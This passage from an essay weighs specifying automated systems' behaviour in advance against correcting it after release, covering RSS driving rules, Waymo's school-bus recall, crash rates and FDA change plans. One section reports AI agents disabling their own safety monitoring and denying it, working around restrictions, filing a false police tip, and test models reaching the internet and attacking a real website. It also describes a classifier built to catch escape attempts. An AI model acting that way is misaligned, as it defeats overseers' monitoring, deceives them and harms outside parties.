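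Most of the disputed requests in the stress test fell into the last row of the table. Grading errors and unclear wording probably account for some of them, so the true share of clear rules that models failed to follow is unknown. Even so, rewriting the Model Spec would probably not have removed most of the failures.

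## The record of deployed systems

The audits of written rules used requests that researchers had made up. Records from deployed systems cover situations that really arose, including some that nobody had thought to test. But these records rarely include a control group, because nobody assigns cars or agents to different kinds of control at random. Companies also often decide which incidents to look for and which to publish.

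Self-driving cars provide two cases, a distance rule with a proof and a fault that engineers corrected after it appeared on public roads.

### A safe distance with a proof

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a set of driving rules written as formulas. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of Mobileye, which supplies driving systems to carmakers, proposed it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) as an alternative to showing safety by test driving alone. They estimated that it would take about 30 billion miles of test driving to show that a car causes at most one death in a billion hours.

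The best-known rule sets the distance to the car in front. It assumes that the front car suddenly brakes as hard as it can, while the rear car keeps accelerating until it responds. Let $v_r$ and $v_f$ be the speeds of the rear and front cars, $\rho$ the response time and $a$ the greatest acceleration during that time. Let $b_{\min}$ be the braking that the rear car can always achieve, and $b_{\max}$ the hardest braking possible for the front car. The rear car must stay back by at least

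$$d_{\min} = v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r+a\rho)^2}{2b_{\min}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_{\max}},$$

or zero if this is negative. The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before it responds. The third is its stopping distance from the speed it has then reached, and the last is the stopping distance of the front car.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second, or about 45 miles per hour. The rear car responds within 1 second, accelerates by at most 2 metres per second squared and brakes by at least 4, while the front car brakes by at most 8. The required distance is $20 + 1 + 60.5 - 25 = 56.5$ metres.

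*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) describes a machine-checked proof that cars following the RSS model don't collide in the direction of travel. The proof holds only within the assumed limits. If worn brakes slow the rear car at 3 metres per second squared instead of the assumed 4, it can keep the full 56.5-metre gap and still hit the car in front at 11 metres per second (about 25 miles per hour).

An engineer can assume worse brakes and slower responses. If the car brakes at 3 m/s² and takes 2 seconds to respond, it must keep a distance of 115 metres. In busy traffic, other drivers will pull into a gap that long, and the car will have to drop back each time.

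The rule also can't stop anyone else from driving badly. According to *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021), RSS would prevent all accidents if every car followed it. On today's roads, a car that keeps its distance may still get hit from behind. Like the specification for ACAS Xu, RSS deals with positions and speeds, for which engineers already have equations. But only measurements on the road can show how often brakes and response times fall outside the limits.

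### A clear rule about school buses

Texas law clearly requires drivers to stop for a school bus that is showing its stop signals, and to stay stopped. Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving unit, had programmed its cars to stop, but in the autumn of 2025 some stopped for a bus and then drove past it while its stop arm was still out.

Waymo explains the cause in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed with the federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. Its cars already had features to keep them from getting in the way of buses and other priority vehicles. In August 2025 a software release changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. After that, a car waiting for a school bus might treat itself as blocking the bus and drive on to get out of the way. The requirement to wait for the bus conflicted with the requirement not to block it,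 and the software wrongly gave priority to the second. Both requirements were sensible and neither was new, and the conflict appeared only when engineers changed the prediction software.

The first known case was on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 miles per hour and then passed a school bus. Waymo found it through its own monitoring. Engineers identified the cause in October, and a safety committee approved a fix on 30 October. All 3,067 affected vehicles had the fix by 17 November, eight weeks after the first known case, and none had to visit a workshop. When Waymo filed the recall in December, it knew of 12 traffic citations linked to the fault and no collisions. It believed the new software handled these situations better than human drivers do, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

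The school district in Austin, Texas, told Waymo on 20 November that five more violations had occurred since the company announced the fix on 5 November. Some of these cars may not have received the update yet, because Waymo didn't finish installing it until the 17th. But School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reports two or three more violations after early December, when the district lent Waymo seven buses for a four-hour test. By mid-January 2026 the district had counted 24 violations.

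The district had also asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while children were travelling to and from school. *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), an email from NHTSA, asked the company whether it had done so or planned to. According to the district, Waymo disagreed with the district's request. A clock and a map are enough to enforce such a rule, so it would have prevented violations during those hours however badly the cars recognised buses. It would also have suspended the service at some of the busiest times of day.

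### After the fix

One of the later violations had a different cause. The National Transportation Safety Board gives a preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On 12 January, a Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus in Austin. It then sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles passed the same bus, and there were no crashes.

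Putting the rule in a fixed program would not, by itself, have prevented this. A program can hold a car still for as long as a stop arm is out, but it relies on a camera system or a person to detect the arm. The same problem arises when the payments assistant relies on a judge to recognise personal data. Waymo could require approval from both the car's software and the remote worker before the car moves, although some cars would then wait unnecessarily behind parked buses.

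On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the fix was adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the fix. The inquiry will also look for the causes of the later incidents. It could lead to a demand for another recall, but NHTSA has not concluded that the fix failed. Waymo says it has had no citations since March, but Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) could not verify this. The NTSB was also still investigating in November.

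The finding that most incidents came after the fix doesn't show that the cars failed to improve. The period after the fix is longer, and Waymo's cars were driving more. NHTSA put their mileage at about two million miles a week in October 2025, while Waymo's totals imply about 3.8 million a week in the spring of 2026. The rate of violations per bus encountered could therefore have fallen while the number of violations rose. NHTSA keeps the total number of incidents confidential, and even that total wouldn't give a rate without the number of encounters.

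The comparison with human drivers has the same gap. Cameras on Austin's 519 buses record a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year by all drivers, compared with 24 by Waymo, but Waymo has only a small share of the city's traffic. We would need to know how often each group meets a stopped bus to tell whether Waymo's cars obey the rule better than people do.

The case shows that a precise legal rule, known in advance, didn't ensure compliance, and that a quick correction can remove one cause of a fault and leave others. A supporter of specifying first could fairly reply that the case doesn't test proof, because nobody had proved anything about how these cars behave near buses. It tests the usual alternative, which is to write the rule down, train and test the system, and repair what goes wrong.

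### Crash rates

The same approach has produced a remarkably good safety record overall. Waymo publishes crash rates for its driverless cars alongside an estimate for human drivers in the same areas. These are the figures for 220.6 million miles up to March 2026:

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.71 | 3.91 | −82% |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.30 | 1.68 | −82% |
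| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.23 | −94% |

Waymo reported in September that the total had passed 270 million miles by the end of June, with 82 per cent fewer injury crashes and 95 per cent fewer serious-injury crashes.

This comparison is observational. The human rates come from police reports and traffic estimates, which Waymo adjusts to match the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It can't yet adjust for the time of day, and it acknowledges that no perfect comparison exists. For injuries, it also assumes that people fail to report 32 per cent of crashes. Without that assumption, the human rate would fall to about 2.66 and the reduction would be smaller, but still about 73 per cent.

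Human drivers as a group include people who are drunk or driving old cars, and a careful driver in a new car would be harder to beat. A study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles partly addresses this by including a comparison group of recent cars with modern driver assistance. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that Waymo had 86 per cent fewer property damage claims and 90 per cent fewer injury claims than that group. Insurance claims also don't depend on whether anyone called the police.

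The reduction varies by type of crash. Waymo's cars had 13 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with 340 expected at the human rate. They had 73 rear-end crashes, compared with 139 expected. These figures count crashes regardless of fault, so the smaller reduction in rear-end crashes may be partly because a car can control its distance from the vehicle ahead but not from the one behind. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), which compares the mix of crash types without using mileage, finds results consistent with the studies of crash rates.

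Deaths are too rare to support such firm conclusions. In the United States, about one person dies per 80 million miles driven. Even if Waymo's cars had been in no fatal crashes in 270 million miles, the $3/n$ bound would only put their fatal crash rate below about one per 90 million miles. The results also may not hold in other conditions. The human benchmark excludes motorways, the cities get no significant snow, and Quartz (2026) reports that the cars travel only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped.

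The crash record is strong evidence that a system can be much safer than people on average without a proof about its behaviour. It isn't evidence that statistical control is better than deterministic control, because nobody has operated a comparable fleet under proved rules, and Waymo's cars combine learned parts with rules that engineers wrote. It also doesn't show whether the cars obey any particular rule. None of the violations that led to the recall caused a collision, so the table doesn't count them. A separate NHTSA inquiry concerns a Waymo car that struck and injured a child near an elementary school in January 2026, and a low average crash rate can't show whether the car should have avoided that crash.

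### Agents that worked around restrictions

The record for AI agents is shorter and consists largely of incidents that developers chose to publish. By mid-October 2026 OpenAI had described 19 cases of misbehaviour by its agents, most from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government didn't hear about it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

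In two other cases, agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken OpenAI's safety monitoring, and one of them then falsely denied doing so. *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (ABC News, 2026) reports that the company thought the agents might have been too persistent in pursuing their tasks, but had no satisfying explanation.

Anthropic described similar behaviour in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). During tests and internal work, its Claude models took unintended actions on real websites, including some that belonged to US government agencies. In most cases the model met a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping. In July, for example, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Anthropic called the overall impact minimal. According to Fortune's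 *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police called the company's two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip unacceptable.

Many of these restrictions, like those on the coding agent that deleted a database, worked only if the model followed them. But an agent without permission to change the monitoring software can't weaken it, and an agent without an internet connection can't fill in a form on a police website.

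Engineers can get access limits wrong too. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models that reached the open internet* describes tests in which Claude models were supposed to attack simulated targets. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. One model attacked a real company's website in four runs, and another uploaded a malicious software package. A network block would have stopped both. The engineers thought they had one, which shows that a fixed barrier is a guarantee only if somebody checks that it is there.

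Anthropic's response combined several kinds of control. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that looks for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. When the classifier flags an action, the system blocks it before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. This control is probabilistic because the classifier can miss an attempt. Anthropic also searched records of recent tests for configuration mistakes. It found several that models had used, though none had led to harm outside the test systems. The classifier and the searches resemble the continuous monitoring that NIST recommends. After the incidents in its October report, Anthropic also suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations, which removed the opportunity for unexpected access.

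Nobody can work out a failure rate from these reports, because developers find only what they search for and decide what to publish. Dividing the known incidents by 481 million transcripts would mean little, since most of those conversations may have given the model no opportunity to do anything similar. There is also no control group of the same agents doing the same work with less access. The case for access limits therefore rests on how those limits work, and the incidents mainly show that instructions are a poor substitute.

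### What it costs to correct late

Supporters of specifying behaviour in advance often also argue that a fault costs far more to fix after release than during design. In *Software Defect Reduction Top 10 List* (2001), the software engineers Barry Boehm and Victor Basili wrote that fixing a problem after delivery is often 100 times as expensive as fixing it at the requirements and design stage. For small, non-critical systems, they put the factor at about five.

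In *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?* (2016), Menzies, Nichols and colleagues tested the general claim that faults take much longer to fix when they last through more stages of a project. They used records from 171 software projects between 2006 and 2014, in which engineers had logged when each fault entered the software, when they removed it and how long the work took. The researchers found no consistent or substantial increase in the time needed to fix faults that lasted longer. They suggest that the effect may be left over from older ways of working and now occur only in some kinds of project.

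The projects all used the Team Software Process, in which teams plan in detail and inspect their work early. This may have kept late faults from becoming expensive, and less careful teams might get a different result. The study also had no control group of similar projects using another method. Even so, the study is a good reason not to assume a factor of 100 when deciding how much to spend on specifications.

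The study measured engineers' time, but not the harm a fault can do before it is corrected. Waymo's engineers needed a few weeks to write and install the update, and during that time children getting on and off the buses were at risk. The main argument for specifying first is that some harm can't be undone, and this holds even if repairs take engineers little time. For ordinary faults, though, the study removes one of the more popular reasons for trying to get everything right before release.

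### Changes agreed in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve the rules for later corrections to a learned system before the product goes on sale. A manufacturer normally needs new permission before it makes a significant change to a medical device. This can be a problem when manufacturers want to retrain their software regularly on new data. Under a law that Congress passed in December 2022, the FDA can approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without another application.

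The FDA's guidance for devices that use AI, which it finalised in December 2024 and reissued in August 2025, says that a plan should contain three things:

- a description of the planned changes
- a protocol for collecting data, retraining the software, testing it and releasing the update, with criteria that the new version has to meet
- an assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes and how the manufacturer will control those risks

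The changes have to stay within the device's intended use. For instance, a company that sells software for spotting strokes on brain scans might plan to retrain it on scans from more hospitals, but it couldn't use that plan to add tumour detection. If a retrained version fails the agreed tests, the company can't release it under the plan.

This combines a fixed rule with statistical evidence. The criterion might require the manufacturer to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that the new version misses fewer than 5 per cent of strokes. A version that finds all 60 strokes in a test set meets it, because the upper bound on its miss rate is $1-0.05^{1/60}$, or about 4.9 per cent. The manufacturer and the regulator agree on the criterion before anyone knows how the new version will perform, which makes it harder to relax the criterion afterwards.

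Repeated updates weaken the evidence from testing. Suppose a company tests 20 inadequate versions over several years, and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of passing by luck. The chance that at least one passes is $1-0.95^{20}$, or about 64 per cent. If the company uses the same scans each time, developers may also gradually fit the software to the test. A good plan therefore needs fresh test data and monitoring after each release.

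Manufacturers began using these plans before the law existed. In its 2021 action plan for AI medical software, the FDA cited a program that guides users through heart ultrasound scans. The agency had authorised it in February 2020, and its maker had used a change control plan to cover future modifications. An authorisation shows that reviewers accepted a plan, but researchers would need to compare patient outcomes to learn whether patients do as well under these plans as they would if the FDA reviewed every change separately.

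A similar plan might have helped Waymo, whose trouble began when a software release changed how its cars predicted what other road users would do. It could have required every release to pass a set of school-bus tests before it reached the road. The tests would have caught the problem only if they included the kind of encounter that went wrong, which is hard to ensure. Waymo's cars committed more violations in Austin even after the four-hour test with the school district's own buses.
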